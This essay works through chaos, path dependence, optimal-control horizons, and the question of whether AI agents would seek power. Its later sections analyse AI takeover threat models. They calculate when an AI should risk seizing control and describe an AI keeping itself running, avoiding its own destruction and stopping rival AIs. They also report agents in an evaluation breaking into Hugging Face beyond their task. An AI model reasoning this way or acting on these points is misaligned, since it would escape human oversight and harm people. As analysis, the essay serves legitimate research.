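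This shows that an early accident can determine whether a later innovation is within reach. But an outcome that depends heavily on history in one environment may be almost inevitable in another. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich grew *E. coli* in conditions that rewarded eating citrate much more strongly, and got dozens of citrate-eating strains, some within about a dozen generations.

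An earlier experiment helps to explain which traits depend on history. In 1995 Michael Travisano, Lenski and two colleagues moved bacteria from the twelve populations to a different sugar and let them evolve for another 1,000 generations. At first the populations differed greatly in how well they could live on the new sugar. Strong selection erased almost all of those differences, but cell size, which mattered less for survival, still reflected the populations' different pasts.

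If this carries over to societies, competition should erase old differences between them in whatever helps them compete, such as military technology, and let other differences last. But societies, unlike bacteria, have libraries, laws and street names, and can decide to revive something their ancestors lost. The experiment shows that chance and repeatability can coexist in one system, but we can't infer from it how much of human history depended on chance, like the citrate, and how much was repeatable, like the growth rate.

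### Eight markets for the same songs

The sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts ran a similar experiment with people. They built a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. More than 14,000 people took part. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The website assigned each of the others at random to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

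The choices of the people who saw no download counts give a rough measure of how appealing each song was. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly in any world, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere. "Lockdown", by 52metro, ranked 26th among people who saw no counts, but came first in one world and 40th in another. Small differences in what the first visitors happened to like grew because later visitors followed their choices.

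The design of the page affected how much depended on these accidents. One version showed the songs in a grid, in no particular order, and another showed them in a list with the most popular at the top. The list made the winners more dominant and the differences between the worlds larger. So the designers could decide how much early visitors mattered without knowing which songs would benefit.

In 2008 Salganik and Watts reported an experiment in which they let a market run for a while, then reversed the download counts shown to some new visitors, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false ranking began to come true, but the very best songs climbed back over time. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, so in this case the early intervention affected the total as well as each song's share.

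52metro's success clearly depended on what the first few dozen visitors did. Their behaviour mattered much less to someone who only wanted the best songs to do fairly well. These markets show how quickly chance can produce different winners, but they lasted only weeks, with no new songs or changes in fashion, so we can't tell whether "Lockdown" would still have been ahead after ten years.

### Passing texts along

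Experiments with language models can run for many more rounds than experiments with people. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Jérémy Perez and colleagues had one copy of a model rewrite a text and pass its version to the next copy, and so on down a long chain. They started chains from different texts and measured how positive, toxic, long and difficult to read each version was.

Many chains moved towards similar values wherever they started. The pull was stronger when the instructions gave the model more freedom, for example to continue a text instead of rephrasing it. It was also stronger for toxicity than for length, so a chain might lose almost all trace of how toxic the first text was but still reflect its length.

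We would expect this from the theorem about Markov chains, since each copy is made only from the previous version and the rule for producing the next one never changes. The long-run result still depends on that rule. Different models pulled texts towards different values, so the ending depends in the long run on which model does the rewriting and on its instructions, much as the shop's long-run trade depends on the bus stop rather than on its first month.

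People show a similar pattern. In 2007 Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky had participants learn a relationship between two quantities from examples, then used each person's answers as the examples for the next person in a chain. Most chains soon settled on a straight line sloping upwards, even if the first person had learned something quite different, because the learners shared an expectation of that kind of relationship.

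In real cultures, someone can go back to the original book or compare several copies, and the people who pass on a story in one century may have different expectations from those in the next. The experiments therefore show how quickly a message can fade when nobody keeps the original, but not that traditions in general must fade.

### When a minority can tip a group

A group can also keep a convention that no individual in it would have chosen. In a 2025 study, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired up language models from a group and asked both to pick a name from the same short list. The models earned points if their names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each model had access only to its own recent rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group. Whole groups still came to agree on one name.

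Some names won more often than others, even when individual models had shown no preference at the start. The bias came from how the models reacted to successes and failures with one another, so testing each model separately might not predict which convention the group would probably adopt.

The researchers then added members that always used a different name. If there were enough of them, the whole group switched. The number needed varied between models and depended on which convention was being replaced. In an earlier experiment with people, Damon Centola and colleagues found that the tipping point was about a quarter of the group.

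Suppose a group of 24 people will switch to a new name for something once six of them hold out for it. If only five do, the others keep using the old name, and the protest has no effect after the five give up. A sixth person joining them would change the name everyone uses from then on. The same act can therefore fade completely or have a lasting effect, depending on how many others have already done it. A historian who studied only failed protests would conclude that protest could not change the convention, while one who studied only the last person to join a successful protest would greatly overestimate what one person can do.

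## How far ahead and how widely an optimal plan must look

Someone who wants a group of 24 people to switch to a new name needs to know how many others insist on using it. She can probably ignore who insists on it in a group in another city, and which name either group will use in fifty years. Mathematicians and engineers have tried to work out how much of the world, and how much of the future, a planner can ignore without choosing worse. They mostly study systems such as power grids, wireless networks and batteries, because they can write down the rules those systems follow.

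### Discounting

A *decision process* is a random process, like the shop that is sometimes busy and sometimes quiet, in which somebody chooses an action at each step. The action affects the reward for that step and the probabilities of the next state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the largest expected total reward.

The total reward over an unlimited future may be infinite, so researchers usually multiply a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward ten steps away counts for 35 percent of its value at γ = 0.9 and 99 percent at γ = 0.999. With this discounting, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ). This number is called the *effective horizon*, and it is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

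A planner can have a discount factor without being impatient. In Tarsney's model, each year brings the same chance that some event wipes out whatever the planner achieved, so her expected total value is the same as if she discounted later years.

### Distance and delay

*Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) studies networks of decision-makers, or agents, each with its own state and reward. In one example, each agent is either infected with a disease or not, and chooses how much to spend on protection. Its chance of infection at the next step depends on its protection and on which of its direct neighbours are infected. Each agent bases its choice only on its own state.

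Suppose you change the present states and actions of everyone more than κ links away from one agent, but leave everyone's policy as it was. Qu and colleagues proved that the agent's expected discounted reward changes by at most

(r̄ / (1 − γ)) × γ^(κ+1)

where r̄ is the largest possible reward in one step. An infection that starts κ + 1 links away needs κ + 1 steps to arrive, so it can't affect any earlier reward, and all the later rewards together are worth at most this much.

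The first part of the formula, r̄/(1 − γ), is the most the agent could ever earn. The second part is therefore the largest share of that maximum that could depend on distant agents.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Largest share that could depend on agents more than 20 links away | Links you must look to bring the share below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.11 | 43 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.81 | 458 |
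| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.98 | 4,602 |

The distance grows almost in proportion to the horizon, as expected from the widening argument. But this is only an upper limit, and distant agents may matter little even when it is high.

In some networks, a distant part can affect your total reward as much as the limit allows. Suppose you own a shop in a row where each shop charges whatever its left-hand neighbour charged the month before, and earns 1 in any month when its price is high. The shop 21 places to your left never changes its price. At γ = 0.999, that shop determines 979 of the 1,000 units you could earn, which is exactly the limit. At γ = 0.9, it determines about 1.1 of 10.

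The shops in the row pass on prices perfectly. Qu and colleagues also proved a stronger limit for networks that mix fast, meaning that each agent's probabilities approach their long-run values quickly under any policies. If the effect of the starting state is multiplied by μ at each step, the decay factor per link is γμ instead of γ. With μ = 0.9, the decay factor beyond 20 links is 0.11 even at γ = 0.999. Fast mixing can therefore keep distant agents unimportant over long horizons, but a network with lasting states doesn't mix fast.

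Both limits also assume that influence moves one link per step, which is reasonable for an infection but not for news. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lets agents observe others several links away before they act. If they can see k links, the guaranteed decay factor per link rises from γ to γ^(1/(k+1)), so influence may fade more slowly with distance. At γ = 0.9 and k = 4, the factor beyond 20 links rises from 0.11 to 0.64. If everyone can observe everyone else, as traders in a world market nearly can, almost no decay with distance is guaranteed.

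### When the planner responds

The limits above assume that everyone's policy stays fixed, but a planner who learned of a distant change might want to change her plan. In *Spatiotemporal Response Decay for Near-Optimal Distributed LQR via System Level Synthesis*, Zhou and Matias (2026) studied optimal plans directly, without discounting. In their networks, each unit's next state is a weighted sum of its neighbours' states and controls, and penalties grow with the square of any deviation from normal. One example would be a large building in which each room has its own heater and loses some heat to the next.

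Researchers have proved that if you disturb one unit in a network, the best response elsewhere shrinks exponentially with time. The response also shrinks exponentially with distance, beyond the distance the disturbance could have travelled by then. For example, if someone opens a window on the third floor, the ideal heating plan for the ninth floor hardly changes. On grid-like networks, the distance over which units need to share information depends on how much extra cost per unit you will accept, but not on the size of the network. Making the acceptable extra cost a hundred times smaller adds only a fixed number of links to that distance.

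The result requires that some control scheme can bring every part of the network back to normal at a rate that doesn't worsen as the network grows. Extinction fails this requirement because no control scheme can reverse it. Any disturbance that wouldn't die out by itself must also affect the objective. Finally, the number of units within a given distance must grow slowly with that distance. In a social network that number can multiply with each link, so many tiny effects from distant people might add up to a large one.

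### Weak interactions

A planner can also avoid discounting by maximising the average reward per step over the long run. Late rewards then count as much as early ones, so the planner can ignore distant influences only if they die out by themselves. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (Qu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) points out that they don't always die out. Planning for some networked systems is equivalent to solving a hard puzzle, such as colouring the points of a network so that no two neighbours match.

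They did find a condition under which influence dies out. For each pair of agents, let C_ij be the most that a change in agent j's present state could change the probabilities of agent i's next state. It ranges from 0 (no influence) to 1 (complete control). An agent's influence on itself, through its state and its action, counts too. If there is a number ρ below 1 such that, for every agent i,

C_i1 + C_i2 + … + C_in ≤ ρ

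then the effect of agents more than κ links away is at most (r̄/(1 − ρ)) × ρ^(κ+1). The effect here is on the agent's total reward measured relative to its long-run average, and the limit holds with no discounting at all.

Suppose a firm's own past and choices can shift its probabilities by at most 0.4, and each of its four trading partners can shift them by at most 0.1. These limits sum to 0.8. If every other firm's sum is no higher, the factor beyond 20 links is about 0.009. With six partners, the sum reaches 1 and the guarantee no longer holds.

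Qu and colleagues found that influence decayed in many randomly generated networks, but they didn't apply the condition to an economy, and it is hard to see how a real one could meet it. A firm's state next month would have to depend mostly on chance, and only a little on its own past, suppliers, customers and lenders combined. Suppose an open shop has a 1 percent chance of closing this month and a closed shop never reopens. Being open now then raises the chance of being open next month from 0 to 99 percent, which counts as an influence of 0.99. The condition requires all influences on the shop to total less than 1, so everyone else's must add up to less than 0.01. Measuring in decades instead of months would lower the 0.99, but many more firms can affect a shop within a decade than within a month.

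The condition is stricter than it needs to be. In *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL*, Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026) give an example with two agents, each of which has an influence of 0.6 on itself. The first also has an influence of 0.6 on the second, but not vice versa. The influences on the second agent add up to 1.2, so it fails the condition. Yet influence still decays by a factor of about 0.6 per step, because it can't flow back from the second agent to the first. Their weaker condition covers this case, though it still assumes that the network can get from any state to any other.

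Chakraborty and colleagues also separate the influence that the environment passes on from the influence that agents pass on by reacting. Suppose one agent's next state exactly copies a second agent's action. If the second agent acts almost the same way whatever happens to it, it passes on little influence, but if it reacts sharply, it passes on nearly all of the influence it receives. Reactions can also create new links. A central bank that changes its interest rate after a crisis abroad connects that crisis to every borrower at home, including those who don't trade abroad.

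Agents who choose partly at random react less sharply, which makes it easier to guarantee that influence stays local. But their choices are also further from optimal, so skilled planners may make influence less local by responding to more of the network.

### The turnpike

The economist Paul Samuelson and his co-authors argued that if an economy's start and goal are far enough apart, it should spend the time between them growing in whatever proportions let it grow fastest, even if nobody wants those proportions at the end. The best growth path, they wrote, is "exactly like a turnpike paralleled by a network of minor roads". A driver going a long way usually takes the turnpike, even if it adds a few miles at each end. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) recounts this history and adds that John von Neumann and Frank Ramsey had noticed the phenomenon earlier.

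Suppose a shopkeeper takes over a warehouse with ten tons more stock than ideal, and has promised to hand it on with the same surplus. A surplus of x tons costs x² dollars a month, and changing the stock at a rate of u tons a month costs u² dollars a month. The table shows her cheapest plan.

| Months until the handover | Smallest surplus along the way | Months with a surplus above one ton |
|---|---|---|
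| 1 | 8.9 tons | 1 |
| 10 | 0.13 tons | 4.6 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 4.6 |

If she has only a month, it isn't worth selling much stock and buying it back. With more time, she sells the surplus, keeps the ideal amount, and restocks just before the handover. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (2020) describes the same three stages in another simple problem, where the time spent away from the steady state has a limit that doesn't depend on the horizon.

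Trélat and Zuazua prove a general version for systems with linear rules and squared costs. If the plan lasts from time 0 to time T, its distance from the turnpike at time t is at most

C × (distance at the start + distance at the end) × (e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t)))

where C and ν don't depend on T. The planner must be able to steer the system to any state, and every deviation must cost something. For other systems they prove a similar result only near a steady state that meets comparable conditions.

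In the middle of a long plan, the best action barely depends on where the system started or where it must end. It still depends on the costs and rules, which determine where the turnpike is. If rents doubled, for example, the shopkeeper's ideal stock would change for the whole period. She also has to deal with any fire or flood that pushes her off the turnpike, and a longer plan leaves time for more of them.

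### When later data can't change today's choice

A battery owner can buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. Suppose her battery is full and can fill or empty within an hour. The price of a full charge is $50 this hour and will be $20 the next. If she wants the battery full after two hours, she can sell now and buy back an hour later, which earns her $30. If she wants it empty by then, she gets $50 by selling now instead of $20 by waiting. Selling now leaves her $30 better off in both cases, so she should do it whatever happens to later prices.

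A *forecast horizon* is a period of data long enough to settle today's choice. According to *How long is long enough?* (2024), which studies energy storage, a planning period qualifies if the best decisions for the part you must commit to now would also be best over an infinite future, regardless of later prices. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) describes a related limit on how far ahead it pays to plan, because profit rises at first as the planning window gets longer and then levels off.

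A forecast horizon reduces what the owner needs to know today, but her goal, profit over ten years, still depends on prices throughout those years. She will need to know next year's prices when next year comes.

The horizon is short here because the battery limits how much earlier choices can affect later ones. If it took ten hours to fill, she would have to look further ahead. If she had a fixed store of grain instead, with no new harvest, there might be no such horizon. A thousand tons would last ten years at 100 tons a year, or a hundred years at 10 tons a year, so the right amount to eat this year keeps changing as the horizon grows. *Treating the Future Equally* finds something similar in a simple model of economic growth without discounting. The longer the planning horizon, the less people should consume at each point in time and the more capital they should hold.

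Discounting provides a forecast horizon whenever one option is clearly ahead. Suppose you can earn between 0 and 1 each year, and after N years the best plan that begins with option A leads the best plan that begins with option B by 1. All later earnings are worth at most γ^N/(1 − γ), so B can't overtake A once that is below 1. This takes 22 years of data at γ = 0.9, 459 years at 0.99 and 6,905 years at 0.999. If the options are exactly level, no amount of data about the near future is enough to choose between them.

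### More than one destination

If a few lasting states decide the long run, a planner may also have to choose between steady states. Suppose society could move from its current state to a better one, losing 50 immediately and gaining 1 a year afterwards. Without discounting, moving is worthwhile if the planner's horizon is longer than 50 years. With a yearly discount factor of γ and no end date, the gain is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so only the more far-sighted planner should move.

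Grüne and Krügel (2021) analyse this pattern in general in *Local turnpike analysis using local dissipativity for discrete time discounted optimal control*. Discounting can make it optimal to stay in a worse steady state forever. If the planner doesn't discount and can steer the system anywhere, moving to the better state is always worthwhile over a long enough horizon.

The planner at γ = 0.99 must look 69 years ahead, because the move is worth making if the better state lasts at least that long and not otherwise. Even if she knows everything about the next fifty years, her choice today depends on a forecast about the late part of this century. In the battery example, looking one hour ahead was enough.

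At γ = 0.98 the gain is worth exactly 50, so both choices are equally good. Economists call such a starting state a *Skiba point*, which *Infinite time horizon spatially distributed optimal control problems with pde2path* (2019) defines, roughly, as a state from which several equally good paths lead to different steady states. It is like a ridge between two valleys, but it separates the best plans rather than the marble's natural paths. Near it, a small change in the starting state or in a forecast can change which steady state the best plan leads to.

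Trélat and Zuazua give a numerical example with two equally good steady states, near 0.06 and 1.96, and a worse one near −1.93. With the final state and the horizon fixed, the best plan heads for the state near 0.06 if the system starts at 1.16 and for the one near 1.96 if it starts at 1.17. A small change in the horizon can matter just as much. If the system starts at −2 and can end anywhere, the best plan stays near the worse state for horizons up to about 2.3 units of time, but moves to a better state for slightly longer ones.

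In another of their examples, there is a single best steady state, but over long periods the optimal plan keeps moving around a circle far from that state. A planner who compared only steady states would miss this plan.

The case for looking only a short way ahead is therefore strongest when the world is well inside one basin, or when moving between states is easy and reversible. It is weakest just before the world settles into a lasting state, which is when Greaves and MacAskill think a choice could matter most.

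### Other planners

One small battery doesn't affect prices, but its rivals might react to what it does. Mathematicians have extended turnpike results to games, in which several players each pursue their own goal. They look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of plans in which no player can gain by changing only their own plan. *Long-Time Behavior of Zero-Sum Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2024) proves a turnpike result for games with linear rules and squared costs in which one side's gain is the other's loss, provided the system is stable in a certain sense. *Turnpike properties in linear quadratic Gaussian N-player differential games* (2025) proves one for games with many players, and leaves open whether the result holds in more general games.

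*Turnpike Estimates and Limiting Behavior for N-Player Differential Games under Displacement Monotonicity* (2026) extends it to a wider class of games. Displacement monotonicity restricts the players' costs. Roughly, it keeps their choices from reinforcing one another so strongly that the game could settle in several different ways. A turnpike can therefore exist even when opponents react to everything, but these theorems largely don't cover arms races, fashions and conventions that can shift from one settled outcome to another.

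Even players with identical interests can have more than one equilibrium. In *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe two agents who each choose *a* or *b*. Both earn 2 if they both choose *a*, 1 if they both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ, so a single planner choosing for both would pick *a*. But if each agent chooses *a* one time in five, then *a* earns either of them 0.4 on average and *b* earns 0.8. Each does better by choosing *b* more often, and they end up both choosing *b*, the worse outcome, although both can see everything and nothing about the distant future is uncertain.

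A forecast horizon is also less reliable when others react. The battery owner's $30 lead depended on later prices being the same whether or not she sold. If selling would prompt a rival to build a larger battery next year, costing her more than $30, it could be a mistake. Two hours of prices are then no longer enough to decide, and she has to look at least as far ahead as the rival's response.

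## Whether depending on less means seeking less control

The battery owner could stop worrying about her rival's response by buying the rival's company. Her profit would then depend on one fewer outside decision, but she would control more of the market. So it isn't obvious that an agent whose goal depends on little will seek little control. Writers on AI disagree about this, partly because they disagree about how much intelligence helps with long-range plans.

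### Diminishing returns to foresight

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that greater intelligence helps much more with short tasks than with long-range strategy. In a chaotic system, a sophisticated forecaster can easily beat a simple rule of thumb over short periods, but the advantage shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead. A supercomputer is very useful for forecasting tomorrow's rain, but the historical average does just as well for a particular day next year.

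They imagined two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and another where AI does every job. They expected the AI engineers to be far more valuable than the AI chief executive, because planning long chains of moves and countermoves works in chess but not in an unpredictable market. If so, an AI with long-term goals would have no decisive advantage over people who use AI for short tasks.

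They also thought long tasks would be hard to train for. An AI rewarded only at the end of a task learns little from attempts that hit a dead end. If each step has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, the AI finishes 37 percent of hundred-step tasks but only about one in 23,000 of the thousand-step tasks.

As evidence, Barak and Edelman cited the cognitive scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and chief executives of large companies about 0.85. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) replies that a trade-off between intelligence and another useful skill, such as charisma, would explain the gap. The numbers fit this explanation well. Suppose employers choose doctors for intelligence alone, and choose chief executives just as strictly but for the sum of intelligence and an unrelated trait. If the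 doctors average 1.2 in intelligence, the chief executives will average 1.2/√2, or 0.85, even though more intelligence would make any of them better at the job.

AI agents have improved quickly since 2022. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer around five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. In 80,000 Hours' later *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, host Rob Wiblin reports that models now complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day.

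These results weaken the doubts about training more than they weaken the argument about chaos, because Barak and Edelman counted writing software as a short-term task. In the trials closest to their AI chief executive, AI managers at a real shop and a café handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork by themselves. When Wiblin recorded his review, models still struggled with complex tasks of this kind.

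### One more day of warning

Hurricane forecasting shows how much can be gained by predicting a chaotic system better. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP story, describes a study in *Nature* of Google DeepMind's weather model. On average, the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day ones. If errors double every day, halving the initial error would also give forecasters one extra day.

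*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October 2026 conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head for southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the beginning. But an individual model's predicted track for a storm can still change wildly from one run to the next, so human specialists decide which models to trust.

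An extra day of warning can matter a great deal. If a city takes sixty hours to evacuate, a reliable forecast two days ahead is too late, but three days is enough. The storm's path still depends on many small disturbances, and residents can escape without controlling any of them.

No amount of intelligence entirely removes the limit on prediction. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would therefore let you predict only about four more hits.

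The same post objects that arguments from chaos would also show that humans can't plan. The important thing is how much predictable structure people have missed so far, and we can't learn that from chaos theory. AI Impacts likewise thinks extra intelligence is less useful in a chaotic system, but not that the benefit is close to zero.

### Doubts about power-seeking

Barak and Edelman's argument is mainly about what an agent could achieve. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions whether it would want much control. He grants that power would help with a wide range of goals, but points out that an agent may not pursue everything that would help it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. It takes a further argument to show that AI agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity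 permanently.

The best-known formal argument is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut itself down or enter a room with three places where it could stay. Shutdown comes first in a quarter of the possible rankings of these four outcomes, so the other three quarters favour staying switched on. More generally, the theorem shows roughly that acts which keep more options open are best on at least as many rankings as acts which keep fewer.

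Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents who value the distant future almost as much as the present would also tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. This would link long-term goals to wide control, but Thorstad finds little argument for it. An agent could keep its options open without overpowering anyone. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might even close off options, because it could leave fewer agents to interact with.

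Thorstad also shows that counting states can easily give a different answer. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a set of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave, in which it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has twelve states and the room still has three, Dreamland contains the top-ranked state in 80 percent of rankings. By the same reasoning, most agents would go there and stay. If the objection is that a sensible agent would see all twelve states as much the same, then counting states was a poor guide to begin with.

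Thorstad's most important objection is that rankings aren't equally likely. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and that isn't just luck. Similarly, training makes some goals far more likely than others. This is a good objection to reading the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't show that training produces safe goals.

Thorstad supports this partly with the behaviour of language models. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an agent will do when it can act.

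### Correcting instead of predicting

Long-range control may be possible even if long-range prediction is not. A pinball player can't plan the whole game, but she can act each time the ball returns to the flippers.

Suppose a ship's distance from its course doubles every day. If it starts one kilometre off and nobody corrects it, it will be more than 1,000 kilometres off after ten days. But a navigator who can see only a day ahead can keep it within two kilometres of its course, however long the voyage, by bringing it back to within one kilometre every morning.

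The mathematician John von Neumann hoped to control the weather. The physicist Freeman Dyson, recalling a talk from around 1950, summarized this ambition as "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* notes that these aren't von Neumann's exact words. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* says that small pushes in the right places can't stabilize every unstable motion, but it also presents methods for controlling chaos.

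Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to control a system. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) uses a set of Lorenz's equations whose attractor has two wings, like a butterfly's. Left alone, the system keeps switching between the wings, but repeated small nudges kept it in one wing. The nudges could be smaller when the controller planned further ahead, because the system had more time to amplify them.

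Controllers can also keep a system from settling. In *Partial control of chaos* (2018), another version of Lorenz's equations moves chaotically for a while and then falls into one of two steady states. Small, well-timed nudges keep it out of both, despite random noise. Someone who disliked both lasting states a society might enter could try something similar, but would have to keep acting for as long as she wanted to postpone them.

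These are toy systems. As of October 2025, *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) reported no known published study that had applied such methods to a realistic simulation of the atmosphere, let alone a real storm.

An agent also has to stay involved to make corrections. The navigator has to be aboard every morning, and AI Impacts notes that anyone controlling the weather would have to adjust their methods daily. An agent that can't see far ahead may therefore have more reason to keep running, and to keep its sensors and its access to the controls. It also has a reason to prevent anything it couldn't correct afterwards, such as its own destruction.

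### Making a footprint smaller

Control can reduce what a goal depends on. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, often swings chaotically. But *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that it can settle upright if you vibrate it fast enough. Its final position then depends much less on how it started and much more on the machine vibrating it.

*Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this idea to other people. It argues that a superintelligent AI would prefer the plan most likely to work. Other things being equal, the AI would choose a plan that takes a week over one that takes a hundred years, because less can go wrong in a week. It would also prefer plans in which other agents make few or no relevant decisions.

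For example, suppose a goal will succeed unless at least one of a hundred people makes a decision that ruins it, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of doing so. The goal has a 37 percent chance of success. If an AI could make all those decisions itself without error, the chance would rise to 100 percent, and the hundred people would no longer be in the goal's causal footprint. A very small footprint may therefore mean that an agent has already taken control of nearly everything the goal used to depend on.

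Taking control can also add to the footprint. The AI's goal would then depend on its own computers and power supply, and on nobody overthrowing it. According to the supplement, the AI would protect itself by building infrastructure that people can't interfere with, and by preventing them from creating rival superintelligences.

### When control is worth the risk

If a failed attempt to take control would ruin the goal in the last example, the AI should try only if its chance of succeeding is above 37 percent. If the goal depended on only five such people, it would have a 95 percent chance of success without an attempt, so an attempt would have to be more than 95 percent likely to work. Here, depending on fewer people gives the AI less reason to seek control. But if the attempt carried no risk or other downside, the AI would gain by taking control in both cases.

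In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's fuller account of the choice, whether an AI has reason to seek power against its developers' wishes depends on how good its best alternative is, how much it values the power, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and how much it dislikes what it would have to do in the attempt.

His example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company. Suppose success is worth 100 to her, failure is worth −50, and her dislike of lying and stealing subtracts 10 either way. With a 50 percent chance of success, the attempt is worth 15. If her present life is worth 60, she would try only if the chance of success were above 80 percent. If it is worth more than 90, she wouldn't try even if success were certain. Her employer can therefore prevent theft with better security or better jobs, as well as by hiring people who hate stealing.

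Many classic arguments about AI assume a system so powerful that it could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Such a system would hardly need to worry about failure, and could probably find a method it didn't object to, so even a slight preference for being in charge might be enough to make it take over. Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible that an AI could reach this position, but thinks we may well be able to prevent it.

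He also requires the agent to care about outcomes far enough ahead to acquire the power and use it. An agent with a coding task due in ten minutes may not have time to break into extra computers. But the faster an agent can gain power, the shorter its horizon can be. In July 2026, after Wiblin had recorded his review, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. They didn't need a goal about the distant future to act well outside their task.

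### Controlling what selects the outcome

If a few lasting states decide the long run, an agent has most reason to control whatever determines which one the world enters. The goal in the earlier example has a 90 percent chance of success in state A and a 10 percent chance in state B, and the two states are equally likely. Making sure that the world enters A raises the chance of success from 50 to 90 percent. Controlling everything that happens afterwards could add at most another 10 percentage points.

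The agent can then ignore most of the world, but it could still need enormous power to control whatever selects the attractor state, which might be a war, a constitution, or the race to build the first superintelligence. The supplement describes stopping rival superintelligences as urgent for an AI, because people might build one at any time.

An agent can also concentrate its control in time. In *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025), a controller for a simple model of the atmosphere measures how fast small differences are growing and intervenes only when the growth is unusually fast. Someone watching such an agent during a quiet period could easily underestimate how much it would do at a critical moment.

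### Four goals compared

The table applies these points to four goals with a forty-year horizon.

| Goal | Causal footprint | Foreseeable dependence | Reach of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detail: no tornado hits one particular barn on a given afternoon | Almost anything that affects the weather | The barn's location and the local tornado rate; the day's weather only shortly beforehand | Usually just the barn |
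| A broad average: the yearly number of tornadoes stays near its historical level | Perhaps only a few large causes, such as greenhouse gases | Much of the footprint | Possibly worldwide |
| Already secure: Osaka is still a large city | Mostly very large shocks | Most of the footprint | Small, unless control is nearly free |
| At a contested boundary: one of two equally popular constitutions becomes permanent | Almost anything before the vote, much less afterwards | Voting rules, campaigns and turnout | Large until the vote |

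The farmer's goal depends on an enormous amount of the world, but she can't tell which butterflies she would need to control. Her best plan is to move the barn somewhere with fewer tornadoes and check the forecast as the day approaches. A planner who could steer storms would also have a reason to control the local weather, though perhaps only in the last week or two before that day.

If Lorenz was right about tornadoes, the insurer's goal depends on far fewer things. But if greenhouse gases change how often tornadoes occur, keeping the average number steady means influencing power stations and cars in every country. In this case, the goal that depends on fewer things requires wider control. An insurer without that power will probably just adjust its premiums.

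An agent might also defend an average by correcting the system directly. *Dynamics tuning with reservoir computer control* (2026) changes a setting in an eight-variable model. The change would normally move the model to a different attractor, but a controller that learns from data keeps it close to the original one.

The easiest case is the goal that Osaka be large in forty years. The city grew back even after the wartime bombing, so ordinary events are unlikely to decide whether the goal succeeds. If it already has a 99.9 percent chance of success, complete control could add at most a tenth of a percentage point. Almost any drawback or risk would outweigh that gain. But an agent that cared about nothing else, and could take control without any drawback or risk, would still want the gain.

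Supporters of the contested constitution have the strongest reason to seek control. In the earlier example of a smooth boundary with weak noise, a push of half a unit raised the chance of success from 50 to 69 percent. If opponents push back equally hard, the chance returns to 50 percent. Each side then has a reason to push harder and to stop the other from pushing at all.

If the boundary is fractal, the agent that knows it best may need very little force. *Controlling systems that drift through a tipping point* (2014) shows that without noise, an arbitrarily small push can send such a system to the attractor the controller wants. With noise, the push must exceed a certain size. An agent could make smaller pushes work by reducing the noise, much of which, in an election, comes from other people's decisions.
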